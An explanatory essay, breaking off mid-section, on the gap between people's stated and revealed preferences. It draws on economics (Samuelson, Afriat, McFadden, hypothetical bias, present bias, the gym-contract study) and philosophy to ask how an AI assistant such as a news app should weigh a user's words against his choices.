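# The gap between what people say they want and what they choose, and whether AI systems should model it

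## Stated and revealed preferences: what the terms mean

A stated preference is what a person says they want. A revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer can infer from the person's choices. The two often disagree. For example, a man might tell his news app that he wants serious reporting on courts and the economy, then open celebrity gossip most evenings. An AI assistant that picks his stories has two conflicting records of his taste, and asking him again would only add to the first. It can't put off deciding between them, because any list it shows him will favor one. Ranking by clicks gives him gossip, while ranking by his instruction gives him articles he mostly leaves unopened.

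The man is the assistant's principal, meaning the person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts. An employer or a developer can also be a principal. The man's request is a stated preference, like a survey answer or a remark in conversation, and his clicks are evidence of a revealed preference. Either may differ from his endorsed preference, which is what he would stand by after informed reflection. He might conclude that half an hour of gossip after work is a fine use of his time, and that he asked for serious news because it sounded better. Or he might wish that the app had kept the gossip out of his sight.

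The gap is a systematic difference between a person's stated and revealed preferences on the same matter. A single stray click is not a gap, and there is no gap if someone asks for economics in the morning and gossip at night and reads accordingly. Words and choices err for different reasons and in different, partly predictable directions. People shade their answers toward what sounds respectable, and they click on whatever is eye-catching and easy to reach. An assistant therefore can't simply average the two, as it could if they were noisy measurements of one quantity. This is the reason for the proposal that an assistant should keep a gap model, an explicit and inspectable representation of how and why the words and choices of the person it acts for differ.

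### Reading preferences from purchases

Both the terms and the habit of trusting choices over words come from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on purchases, because economists can observe purchases but not satisfaction. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in older models a preference comes first and the choice follows from it, while in revealed preference theory the choice comes first and the preference ordering is only a formal way of representing it.

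Suppose a shopper buys basket x when basket y would have cost no more. She could have had y and she took x, so she has revealed a preference for x over y. The weak axiom of revealed preference, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand set out in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (2019), forbids her to reveal the opposite preference on some other occasion. A violation takes only two purchases. Let the goods be apples and pears, and write each pair with apples first:

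| Prices | She buys | Cost | She could have bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 4 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | (1, 2) | 4 |

Both times she buys more of whichever fruit is more expensive, and both times the other basket would have left her with one coin unspent. No fixed ranking of the two baskets explains both purchases. Her taste may have changed between the two days, or she may have misread a price tag or taken a high price as a sign of quality, but we can't tell from the purchases alone.

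The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so a shopper can satisfy it while revealing a preference for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 rules out such loops of any length. Houthakker and Paul Samuelson, who proposed the weak axiom, both assumed that an observer could see a consumer's entire demand function, but nobody has data on what a person would buy at every combination of prices and income.

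Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem applies to the data people actually have, which is a finite list of purchases. Either the list contains a loop of revealed preferences in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one bought, or there is a utility function that explains every purchase on it. A utility function here is a rule that gives each basket a number, such that the shopper always buys a basket with the highest number among those they can afford.

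The theorem also turns the search for such a function into arithmetic. For each purchase t, the observer looks for a utility level U(t) and a positive number λ(t), which one can read as the worth of an extra coin at that moment. For every pair of purchases s and t they must satisfy

U(s) − U(t) ≤ λ(t) × [cost of basket s at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t].

For the fruit shopper, the bracket is 4 − 5 = −1 both times, so U(2) − U(1) must be at most −λ(1), and U(1) − U(2) must be at most −λ(2). Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −[λ(1) + λ(2)]. This is impossible when λ(1) and λ(2) are both positive, so no utility function fits her choices.

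Passing the test proves less than failing it. *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2019) shows that consumers can satisfy the weak axiom without maximising any utility function, in which case the usual methods for recovering their preferences may yield little. Afriat's stronger condition does guarantee a utility function, but the function need not be unique or describe anything the person values on reflection. The same applies to choices about what to read. A man who opens gossip every evening and regrets it every morning is choosing consistently, and a utility function that ranks gossip highest fits his choices exactly.

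### Choices with chance in them

Few people are that regular. On some evenings the man does open the serious story, and a strict consistency test would count the reversal against him. The random utility model handles this by letting the chance of choosing an option rise with its utility. The scientific background paper for the Nobel Prize (2000) in economics, which Daniel McFadden shared with James Heckman, describes McFadden's version. The utility of option i is a sum, v(i) + ε(i), where v(i) is the part the analyst can account for and ε(i) is everything else. The person picks the option with the highest total. If the ε terms are independent and follow a particular distribution, the Gumbel, the probability of choosing i takes the logit form:

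P(i) = exp[σv(i)] / Σⱼ exp[σv(j)]

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options. The parameter σ is large when the random part is small, and as σ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the option with the highest v approaches 1.

If the serious story has a value of 1, the gossip has a value of 2, and σ = 1, the chance that he opens the gossip is e² / (e¹ + e²), or 7.39 / 10.11, about 73 per cent. The chance rises to 95 per cent when σ = 3 and falls to 55 per cent when σ = 0.2.

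An assistant has to run this calculation backwards, from clicks to values, which raises two difficulties. The first is that clicks determine only the product of σ and the difference in value. A 73 per cent share for gossip fits a difference of 1 with σ = 1 and a difference of 5 with σ = 0.2 equally well. The man may mildly prefer gossip and choose fairly consistently, or greatly prefer it and choose erratically.

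The other difficulty is that, under the logit formula, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the app adds a second gossip story almost identical to the first. The formula predicts that serious news will fall from 27 to 16 per cent of his clicks. It is more likely that the two gossip stories will split the old gossip share and serious news will keep its 27 per cent. An assistant that fits the formula to the resulting clicks would then estimate the difference in value at about 0.3 instead of 1, even though his taste for gossip had not changed. Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and McFadden later developed more general models that relax the property.

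The assumed source of the randomness also matters. Psychologists who worked on these models earlier, such as Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce, treated choice itself as probabilistic. McFadden treated each person's choice as fully determined and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know. On McFadden's reading, the man chose serious news one evening because something the app had not recorded, such as a big court ruling, made that story the better one for him that night. If his choices are themselves random, some of his clicks may be mistakes. The formula is the same under both readings, and machine learning researchers later borrowed it as a model of noisy human choice.

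The model had a famous success in forecasting. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that his team surveyed commuters around San Francisco before the BART rail system opened and predicted that it would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. McFadden acknowledged that the team was right partly for the wrong reasons, having overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. Such errors can cancel out in a total, but an assistant serves one person, and much of what distinguishes that person from others of the same age and income is in the ε term, which McFadden's method treats as random.

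### Asking people

McFadden also concluded from the decades after BART that forecasts of demand for new products get much better when researchers not only observe people's choices but also ask what they would do in well-structured hypothetical situations. This is surprising from the economist who did most to make choices measurable.

Economists have two main ways of asking people about their preferences. In contingent valuation, the researcher describes a programme, such as one that would prevent oil spills, and asks respondents what it is worth to them. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) lists the usual formats: asking for the most a person would pay, offering a series of prices that depend on earlier answers, or stating one cost and asking for a yes or no vote, as in a referendum. In a choice experiment, respondents pick between alternatives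 that differ in several attributes at once (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, 2016). For example, one lake might be cleaner but cost the household $40 more a year. The analyst uses many such choices to estimate what each attribute is worth, often with the same logit formula.

An assistant mostly receives free text, which is a looser kind of statement. "More serious news, please" includes no price, no quantity, and no indication of what the user would give up. But free text lets the user add a reason or an exception for Sundays, which a click does not.

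Many economists deeply distrust what people say about their own preferences. Easterlin (2004), in *Economics and the Use of Subjective Testimony*, quotes Victor Fuchs, a former president of the American Economic Association, as saying that economists care about what people do and have little interest in how they explain it. Easterlin also cites Deirdre McCloskey's observation that one can make a room of economists laugh aloud by jokingly proposing a questionnaire to settle a disputed point. Yet economists rely on surveys for basic facts such as prices and employment, as Boulier and Goldfarb pointed out in *On the use and nonuse of surveys in economics* (1998).

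The serious objection to stated preferences is that people don't have to act on what they say. Johnston and colleagues cite a 1965 version of it: "ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response". There is evidence for this. Arrow and colleagues, a panel that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, reviewed several studies comparing what people said they would pay with what they paid. Norwegians reported a significantly higher willingness to pay for membership of an environmental organisation than they showed when they could actually contribute. In a study of two Montana rivers, more people offered to give when the gift was hypothetical, but those who gave real money gave amounts not much different from the hypothetical ones. This suggests that people overstated whether they would give, but that the amounts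 they named were fairly reliable.

In one survey, respondents said they would pay, on average, as much to save 2,000 migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. The panel found this hard to square with any consistent set of values. It noted, however, that the survey had described 2,000 birds as much less than 1 per cent of the population and 200,000 as about 2 per cent, so respondents may have taken both to mean "hardly any". Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, drew a harsher conclusion from results like this, arguing that the surveys fail because respondents have no preference to report. If they are right, some apparent gaps between stated and revealed preferences are not real, because people made up their survey answers on the spot.

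Defenders of these surveys have at least a good partial reply. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, argued that a survey can work much like a ballot, giving people reason to answer truthfully, when they believe that the government may act on the results, that they will have to pay if it does, and that the yes-or-no offer will not affect later offers. Johnston and colleagues also treat such incentives as important for validity, and they add that later studies have largely established that answers can respond to the size of the good, as they did not in the bird study. Some of the oddities also appear outside surveys. People ask far more to give a thing up than they would pay to get it, and Carson reports that the difference is similar in surveys and in market-based tests. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* collects such parallels and argues for judging stated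 preferences against what people do, not against the predictions of rational choice theory alone.

People also value some things that their choices can't reveal. Carson and co-authors estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid another spill like the *Exxon Valdez*. Lost recreation in the area, which economists can estimate from behaviour, came to about $4 million. Most of the people behind the larger figure would never visit Alaska, and nothing they bought could show that they cared about its coast. The $3 billion estimate is open to doubt, but a method that looked only at choices would have valued the concern of everyone who stayed at home at zero. It would also miss a principal's wishes about anything they have never had occasion to choose.

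### What has to be true before a choice reveals a preference

Inferring a preference from a choice requires assumptions, which are easy to overlook because the click itself is not in doubt. One is that the chooser has correct beliefs about the options. Suppose a man opens a story expecting from its headline to read about an inquiry into a minister's finances, but the story is about the minister's divorce. Anyone inferring his preferences from the click log would wrongly conclude that he wanted to read about the divorce. Philosophers who base a person's good on what they would want if fully informed start from cases like this one.

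The observer must also know which options the person was choosing among. Someone who takes an orange when the only other fruit is an apple has shown a preference for the orange. Someone who leaves a shop with an orange has shown much less, because the observer doesn't know what else they considered. An app keeps a record of everything it displayed, but that record doesn't show what the user noticed, so inferring a preference from it requires a further assumption about attention. McFadden gives the example of drivers who respond more to parking charges than to the depreciation of their cars. An observer who ignored differences in attention would conclude that drivers mind losing a dollar to parking more than losing a dollar of resale value.

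Finally, the choice must be free of error. Errors can be random, such as tapping the wrong button, or systematic. Present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now, is a contested case because it is unclear whether to count it as an error or a preference.

McFadden thought that forecasts assuming self-interest are often approximately right even when these assumptions fail. He accepted that people are less consistent than simple theory implies and that their perceptions mislead them, but argued that they learn protective habits, such as adding up the distances on a map instead of judging by eye. This defence is plausible for commuting, where a bad route wastes twenty minutes every day and the traveller is likely to notice. It is weaker for an evening on a news app, where each poor choice does little harm and nothing shows the user the total.

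Amartya Sen's objection applies even when all these assumptions hold. In the 1977 essay "Rational Fools" (*Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006, reproduces the central passage), Sen observed that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise what they think should be done, and describe what they actually do. Sen asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" and thought that someone with no use for these distinctions must be a bit of a fool.

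The argument depends on a distinction between three motives that Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, identify in Sen's essay: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. With sympathy, other people's fortunes affect how well off a person feels, so helping them is partly a way of feeling better. A committed person may instead act because they think it right, even if doing so makes them worse off.

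Suppose that one evening the man skips the gossip and reads a long report on a famine. He may find the politics gripping. The suffering may distress him, and learning more may ease the distress. Or he may get no pleasure or relief from the report and finish it because he thinks a citizen ought to know. The log entry is the same in every case. An assistant that took it as a sign of enjoyment would recommend another famine report the next evening, even if he felt he had done his duty and wanted to go back to gossip.

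## Why words and choices come apart

Psychologists have mostly studied the gap by asking people whether they plan to exercise, eat better or go for a cancer screening, and later checking whether they did. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined six meta-analyses covering 465 studies and found an average correlation of 0.42 between intention and later behaviour. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found almost the same correlation, 0.41, for exercise alone. Intentions therefore account for about 17 per cent of the variation in behaviour (the square of the correlation).

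The correlation between intentions and behaviour may overstate the effect of intentions, because someone who already runs every week will both intend to run and run. To deal with this problem, Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) collected 47 experiments in which researchers had randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations on average and changed behaviour by 0.36. Some of that change in behaviour probably had nothing to do with intentions. Conner and Norman report that 15 other experiments barely moved intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20, perhaps by making people more confident. But the experiments that moved intentions most also tended to move behaviour most, so intentions seem to matter.

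Differences between people help explain why they fail to follow through better than averages do. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable over time and at 0.27 among people whose intentions were not. Some of the apparent gap therefore comes from people changing their minds between the survey and the act, without either being a mistake. Six studies in *The Moderating Power of Impulsivity*, a review of research on planned behaviour, found that follow-through depends on how impulsive a person is, as we would expect if temptation were the cause. Follow-through is also weaker among people in deprived circumstances, who may have less time and money to carry out the same plan. An AI assistant would need to respond differently to a change of mind, temptation, and a lack of time or money.

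### Answers with nothing at stake

Economists call the difference that the NOAA panel found between hypothetical and real payments "hypothetical bias". Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, gathered 462 comparisons from 87 studies and divided the hypothetical amount by the real one. The average ratio was 2.11, so on average people said they would pay about twice what they did pay. A minority of very large ratios pulled the average above the median, which was 1.41. An assistant that halved every stated amount would have underestimated the real payment in more than half of these comparisons.

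Other studies report different figures. Kanya et al. (2019) reviewed 159 comparisons and found that the ratio of stated to actual payments averaged 3.2, though their statistical model gave a pooled estimate of 1.79. Individual ratios ranged from 0.7 to 11.8, so people sometimes pay more than they said they would. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found an average overstatement of 21 per cent. *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ* (Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler, 2025) found no significant overstatement among more than 2,100 German and French investors. People usually overstate what they will pay, but no single correction factor applies in general.

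Budgets may explain part of the overstatement. Schmidt and Bijmolt expected a larger bias for expensive products, because people answering a survey can offer money they don't have, and they found one. If a cyclist with €600 in the bank says she would pay €2,000 for a bicycle, her answer is wrong as a forecast of what she will spend, but it may sincerely express how much she would like the bicycle.

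To bring answers closer to actual payments, survey researchers can warn respondents beforehand that people tend to overstate what they would pay (a technique known as cheap talk), persuade them that their answers will affect what happens, or ask how certain they are and count an unsure yes as a no. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that all three help. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, the average ratio was 1.42 with such corrections and 2.52 without them, but the two sets of studies also differed in other ways, so the techniques may not explain the whole difference.

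Hypothetical bias extends beyond prices. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave volunteers £20 and told them that another person was about to receive a series of painful electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, a volunteer could spend up to £1 to weaken the next shock, and spending the full £1 cancelled it. A random draw at the end could multiply the money they kept by up to ten. The volunteers met the other person, felt a mild sample shock themselves, and watched the person's hand react on a video link. The other person was actually working with the researchers, and the video was a recording. The researchers excluded four people who seriously doubted the set-up.

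The 20 people who made the choice for real kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people, who only read a description of the situation, said they would keep £1.53 on average. When the researchers asked 88 others to predict the result, 74 per cent wrongly expected people to be kinder when the shocks were real.

Some of the difference must come from how the question was asked. The written version asked people whether they would keep their £20 or spend it to stop the shocks. The real task let them give up a little at a time, and someone who would be ashamed to keep the whole £20 might still keep 60p a round. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues therefore made the imaginary version more like the real one in three steps. They lengthened the description, then had people work through all 20 rounds on a computer, and finally added the meeting and the sample shock, so that only the money and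 the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more at each step. In the last version they kept about as much as people had kept for real, although groups of 15 and 20 are too small to rule out a difference of a few pounds.

This counts against the view that people overstate their generosity simply because their answers have no consequences. Answers in the last version still had none, but people could now picture the situation properly. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, a study of moral dilemmas, suggests a related reason, which is that people judging a situation calmly mispredict what they will want once their emotions are involved. Psychologists call this the hot–cold empathy gap. Hypothetical bias therefore seems to cover at least two problems: answers have no consequences, and questions lack detail. Making the answer binding addresses the first. To address the second, an assistant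 might do better to ask a user about a particular evening, such as last Tuesday, than about evenings in general.

### What people will admit and what they can express

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that the listener will approve of, so the direction of the distortion depends on who is listening. A teenager may tell a teacher that he follows the news and tell his friends that he never looks at it. To detect this, a researcher could change the audience, for example by letting people answer anonymously, while keeping the question and the stakes the same. If the answers change, that is a sign of social desirability, whereas hypothetical bias should respond to changes in the stakes or the detail.

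FeldmanHall and colleagues asked the people who made real choices how much they had felt watched. The ratings did not correlate significantly with how much money people kept, and if anything, those who felt more watched kept more. But only 15 people answered, and the ratings covered only the real choices, so they can't show whether the people who read the written description were trying to look kind.

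An audience can also distort choices. When people order food, donate or vote by show of hands in front of others, what they say in private may be more honest than what they choose in public.

People sometimes try to describe what they want and fail, and marketing scholars have long assumed that this is common. According to textbooks cited by Schmidt and Bijmolt, consumers can't accurately state what they would pay for a product when asked directly. The textbooks recommend having them choose among products and calculating the price from their choices. When Schmidt and Bijmolt compared both methods against real payments, the calculated prices overstated what people would pay by about 10 percentage points more than the direct answers did. People are apparently better at naming a price than the textbooks claim, though they did worse with specialty goods, whose usefulness is harder to judge.

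Most wishes are harder to state than a price, which is a single number. The wording of a question can also determine which part of a person's view comes out. Conner and Norman report that ratings of how pleasant an activity is correlate with behaviour at 0.30, while ratings of how healthy or valuable it is correlate at 0.19. Someone asked about the benefits of running may accurately call it valuable, yet stay on the sofa because he dislikes it. Similarly, an app that asks a man which news matters will get a different answer from one that asks what he enjoys reading.

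People sometimes struggle to put what they want into words. The resulting errors have no consistent direction, unlike those caused by wanting to look good. A man who asks for "serious news" may want longer articles, calmer headlines or fewer stories about divorces. People writing instructions for AI agents face the same difficulty. If this difficulty causes the gap between what he says and what he chooses, letting him pick out what he means from a few examples should narrow it, even when he answers in private and has nothing at stake.

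### Motives people hide from themselves

In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue that people are often wrong about their own motives because being wrong is useful. The biologist Robert Trivers had argued in the 1970s that natural selection could favour self-deception, since someone who believes a false story shows fewer signs of lying when they tell it.

In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Why we have to lie to ourselves*, Hanson explains why people would need to hide their motives in particular. Human groups punish people who break their rules, and many of the rules concern motives. For example, hitting someone is forgivable only if it was an accident. Everyone therefore needs a respectable account of why they act as they do. Hanson compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who explains decisions without having made them.

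Simler and Hanson look for hidden motives by starting with the usual explanation of an activity, collecting facts that don't fit it, and looking for a motive that fits better. One of their examples is schooling, which they take from the economist Bryan Caplan. Hanson says two facts are odd if people go to college to learn. The final year raises their pay about three times as much as other years do, though they don't learn more in it. Hanson was also able to sit in on Stanford classes for free without registering, and one of the professors was pleased enough to write him a recommendation. These facts make more sense if students mainly want to show employers that they are clever, conscientious and willing to conform.

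On this theory, the error is in what people say, which favours motives that other people respect. Hanson expects people to be franker in a bar than on a stage, as they also would be if they were deliberately misstating their motives. But promising people anonymity should not remove the distortion completely, because they have come to believe what they say.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), Hanson said that "well over 90 percent" of behaviour in rich societies comes down to signalling, or showing one's qualities to others. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that much modern behaviour, such as visiting the Minneapolis Institute of Art at 74, could be an accidental by-product of traits that evolved for very general purposes. Hanson replied that people still respond to old cues, such as whether something is difficult or expensive.

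Cowen then asked about introverts, who seem to avoid display, and Hanson suggested that they are signalling too, by showing that they have little to hide. This is a weakness in the theory, because if both display and the lack of it count as signalling, it is hard to think of behaviour that would count against the theory. The puzzles about schooling are also weaker evidence than Simler and Hanson need. They suggest that a diploma works partly as a signal, but plenty of students say openly that they are at college for the diploma, and those students are not deceiving themselves.

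Hanson suggests that one way to tell hidden motives from ordinary ignorance is to look at what people bother to find out. He told Wiblin and Harris that new college students know a good deal about their dormitory and meal plan but hardly anything about the jobs their subject leads to, which is suspicious if they are there to prepare for a career. However, impatience would produce the same pattern, because the dormitory matters this month and the career is four years away. In a 2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that if people are merely ignorant, they should talk more clearly about a subject as they come to understand it, whereas if they have hidden motives, their talk should become vaguer and more symbolic. He thinks he sees this happening but offers no measurements.

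A better test follows from Hanson's view of medicine. He thinks that people buy treatment for relatives partly to show that they care, and give little thought to whether it works because onlookers can't tell. If he is right, buyers who already know which treatments work should choose more carefully once they learn that onlookers know too. That result would be good evidence that people want to impress others, but it wouldn't show whether they know this about themselves.

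### Plans that change when the moment comes

The remaining causes distort choices. Present bias undoes plans that a person made sincerely. Economists usually represent it with two discount factors, β (beta) and δ (delta). The value that a person places today, on day t, on everything from today onwards is

U(t) = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + δ³u(t+3) + …]

Here u(t) is the satisfaction of day t, or the discomfort if it is negative. The factor δ reduces the value of an outcome a little more for each day of delay. The factor β reduces the value of everything after today by the same proportion, and it is below 1 for someone with present bias. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) cites estimates of β between 0.5 and 0.8, based on real-world behaviour.

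Suppose that going to the gym on Monday takes a woman 8 units of effort that day and brings her 10 units of health on Tuesday. Let β be 0.7 and, for simplicity, let δ be 1. On Sunday both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the visit is worth 0.7 × (−8 + 10) = 1.4, and she plans to go. On Monday the effort is immediate and only the benefit is discounted. The visit is now worth −8 + (0.7 × 10) = −1, so she stays at home, even though she has learned nothing new about the gym.

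Ordinary impatience does not have this effect. If β is 1 and δ is 0.9, the visit is worth (0.9 × −8) + (0.81 × 10) = 0.9 on Sunday and −8 + (0.9 × 10) = 1 on Monday, so she plans to go and goes. More impatience of this kind could make the visit look bad, but it would do so on both days.

What she says on Sunday depends on how well she can predict her own choices. Economists call her sophisticated if she foresees Monday's decision. She may then say that she would like to go but probably won't, or look for a way to commit herself to going. If she is naive, she expects to see things the same way on Monday, and she sincerely predicts a visit that will not happen. Many people are presumably in between.

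Present bias can look like social desirability, since in both cases people praise exercise and then avoid it. Offering people a private, binding choice in advance would help distinguish the two. Someone who praises exercise only to impress others has no reason to commit to it in private, but the woman on Sunday would sign up for Monday.

### Paying for a gym and staying at home

Gym contracts are close to such a test, because people pay for them in advance with their own money. DellaVigna and Malmendier obtained billing and attendance records for 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years. Staff swiped a card at each visit, so the attendance figures do not depend on memory. Two of the clubs offered a monthly contract for $70 to $85 that renewed automatically, a one-year contract paid up front at the price of ten months, and a ten-visit pass for $100.

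The 866 people who took a monthly gym contract without a large subsidy from their employer went an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months. That worked out at $17.27 a visit, compared with $10 using the pass. Eighty per cent would have saved money by paying per visit. Those who joined earliest spent an average of $1,423 over their whole membership, $614 more than if they had paid per visit.

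Here two choices by the same person conflict, so trusting choices over words does not settle what the person wants. The contract makes sense for someone who goes to the gym about twice a week, but the attendance record shows that the person goes once. DellaVigna and Malmendier warn that a researcher who saw only the contracts would have greatly overestimated how much these people exercised.

Members most likely chose the flat fee because they expected to go more often. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 48 people in a California shopping mall, and those who used a gym expected to go 9.50 times in the next month. The average in the club records was 4.17. The forecasts and the records come from different people on opposite sides of the country, so the comparison is rough. But the flat fee would be a good deal at nine or ten visits a month. When the researchers asked the 48 to suppose they would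 go only five times, 30 preferred the pass.

Members were also slow to cancel, although it took only a letter or a trip to the club. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, which cost the member $187, and one in five waited at least four months.

Forgetting would explain the late cancellations, but not why people overpaid from the start or expected to go so often. People who knew they were forgetful would also have reason to avoid a contract that renews automatically, yet nearly nine in ten members chose one.

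Sophisticated present bias explains the overpayment better, since a person might pay a flat fee to push herself to go. But a sophisticated person would not put off cancelling for long. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate an average delay of about 5 days with β at 0.8, and less than 15 days even with β at 0.5. A naive person puts off the cancellation letter each day, sure that she will write it tomorrow. With β at 0.7, the calculations for naive people match both the delay of roughly 60 days or more in the records and the one in five people who waited four months.

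One group of members knew about the cheaper option, because their health insurer sent them a list showing both a discount on contracts and a price of $6 for a single visit. The 1,566 people in this group who chose the monthly contract still paid an average of $10.31 a visit, so ignorance of the cheaper option doesn't explain their choice. Pressure from sales staff is harder to rule out, and DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that it could account for most of their findings. But nobody was selling anything in the mall, so sales pressure would not explain the high forecasts there.

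However, the study does not show that present bias is the cause. As DellaVigna and Malmendier point out, people who overestimate how efficient they will be next month would behave the same way even if they had no problem with self-control. One could try to distinguish the two explanations by showing members their own attendance records and then offering them the option of a penalty for missed visits. Members who had only misjudged their schedules would switch to the pass, while those with present bias, now aware of it, might pay to be subject to the penalty.

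### Inattention, false beliefs and constraints

People who aren't paying attention tend to end up with the default or the most conspicuous option. A gym member who has stopped thinking about the gym stays enrolled under the monthly contract but drops out at the end of the year under the annual one. An observer who inferred what she wants from her enrolment would reach opposite conclusions under the two contracts.

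The club records show this pattern. A little over a year after joining, monthly members were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to still be enrolled, even though they had paid extra for the freedom to leave and the annual contract had attracted the keener users. Either forgetting or naive procrastination could produce this result. A reminder should distinguish the two, because a member who forgot would cancel when it arrived, while a procrastinator would decide to do it tomorrow. In a news app, the simplest test of inattention is to move the gossip down the page and see whether the man still finds it.

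People with a false belief tend to choose whatever would be best if the belief were true. Researchers can test for this by correcting the belief and seeing whether the choice changes. When the people in the mall assumed a realistic number of visits, most of them wanted a different contract. Many of the insurer's members still took the monthly contract after learning the price of a single visit, so ignorance of that price does not explain their choice. They may instead have had a false belief about themselves, which is harder to correct than a belief about a price.

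Finally, a person may know exactly what she wants and be unable to have it. She may choose something cheaper because she lacks money, or something quicker because she lacks time. Conner and Norman suggest that this is why intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, who find the same goal harder to reach. What she says may be accurate and her choice may be the best available, but an observer would be wrong to read that choice as what she would pick if she could have anything. If a free class or an hour of childcare closes the gap, a constraint was the cause.

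Other people can also constrain a choice. A customer may sign a contract to end a conversation with a salesman, and an employee may agree to a late meeting because the manager suggested it. Letting people choose alone tests for this kind of pressure. Varying the audience also tests whether social desirability affects what people say, so it matters whether their stated preference or their choice changes.

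### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | What it mainly distorts | Usual direction | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical bias | Words | Towards paying more and behaving better | The answer moves towards the choice when it becomes binding or the situation becomes vivid |
| Social desirability | Words | Towards what the listener approves of | The answer changes with the audience |
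| Difficulty in expressing a preference | Words | None in particular | The gap shrinks when the person can point to examples |
| Self-deception about motives | Words | Towards respectable motives | The account survives anonymity, but choices follow what onlookers know and not the stated aim |
| Present bias | Choices | Towards immediate rewards and away from immediate effort | The person chooses differently in advance and at the moment, again and again |
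| Inattention | Choices | Towards the default or the most conspicuous option | A reminder or a new layout changes the choice |
| False beliefs | Choices | Towards what would be best if the belief were true | Correct information changes the choice |
| Constraints | Choices | Towards what is affordable, quick or socially safe | The choice changes when money, time or privacy becomes available |

These tests are less clear-cut in practice than in a table, because several causes can affect one person at once. A man may slightly exaggerate his interest in court reporting and also give in to gossip when he is tired.

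Even when the gap has only one cause, it can have opposite explanations. If the man with the news app asked for serious news because it sounded better, he wants gossip, and the app should go by his clicks. If the cause is present bias, he wants serious news, at least when he plans ahead, and his clicks come from evenings when he didn't follow his plan. His request and clicks are the same in both cases, so more months of the same data would not show which explanation is right.

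The app could let him choose tonight, in private, the list he will see tomorrow, with no changes allowed. If he was only trying to sound respectable, he should choose gossip. If present bias is the cause, he should choose serious news. But he might also choose the serious list because it makes him feel well informed, and then not read it. DellaVigna and Malmendier considered the same possibility for gym members, who might be paying to feel virtuous. They doubted it, partly because a ten-visit pass should give much the same feeling for less money. The app has no such comparison, so it would have to track whether he reads the articles when the gossip is unavailable or just closes the app.

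## Which of the two has authority over what is good for a person

Suppose the news app's test shows that the man has present bias. That explains why his request and his clicks differ, but not which of them the app should follow. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that people can be mistaken both in what they do and in what they believe, so an AI system can't learn what it ought to do just by studying either. Someone also has to judge what matters.

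One could give authority to the man's choices, his words, or what he would endorse after informed reflection. One could also deny that he has a definite preference for the app to find.

### Letting choices decide

Economists call the first view consumer sovereignty, and it is most convincing in small matters. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) see no reason to second-guess a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. She will be the one eating it, and she knows her own tastes better than any official does. The same modesty supports deferring to adults about larger things. Thoma (2020), discussing a book by the economist Robert Sugden, counts humility about other people's interests in favour of basing welfare economics on choice. Deference also gives people some protection against governments and companies that are sure they know better.

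A person's choices often conflict even when nothing important about the options has changed. Beshears and colleagues describe four American companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25 and 43 per cent had joined six months after starting work. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86 and 96 per cent were in the plan. Laibson (2010) gives participation rates for a typical firm after a year: 40 per cent if employees have to sign up, 50 per cent if they only have to tick a box, 70 per cent if the employer makes everyone choose, and 90 per cent with automatic enrolment. Laibson asks which of these preferences should count. Deferring to choice doesn't answer the question, because employees chose, or at least accepted, the outcome in all four cases.

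### Gabriel's objections, and whether words escape them

Gabriel raises three further objections to aligning AI with revealed preferences. Most of them also apply to what people say they want, so they favour stated preferences less than they might seem to.

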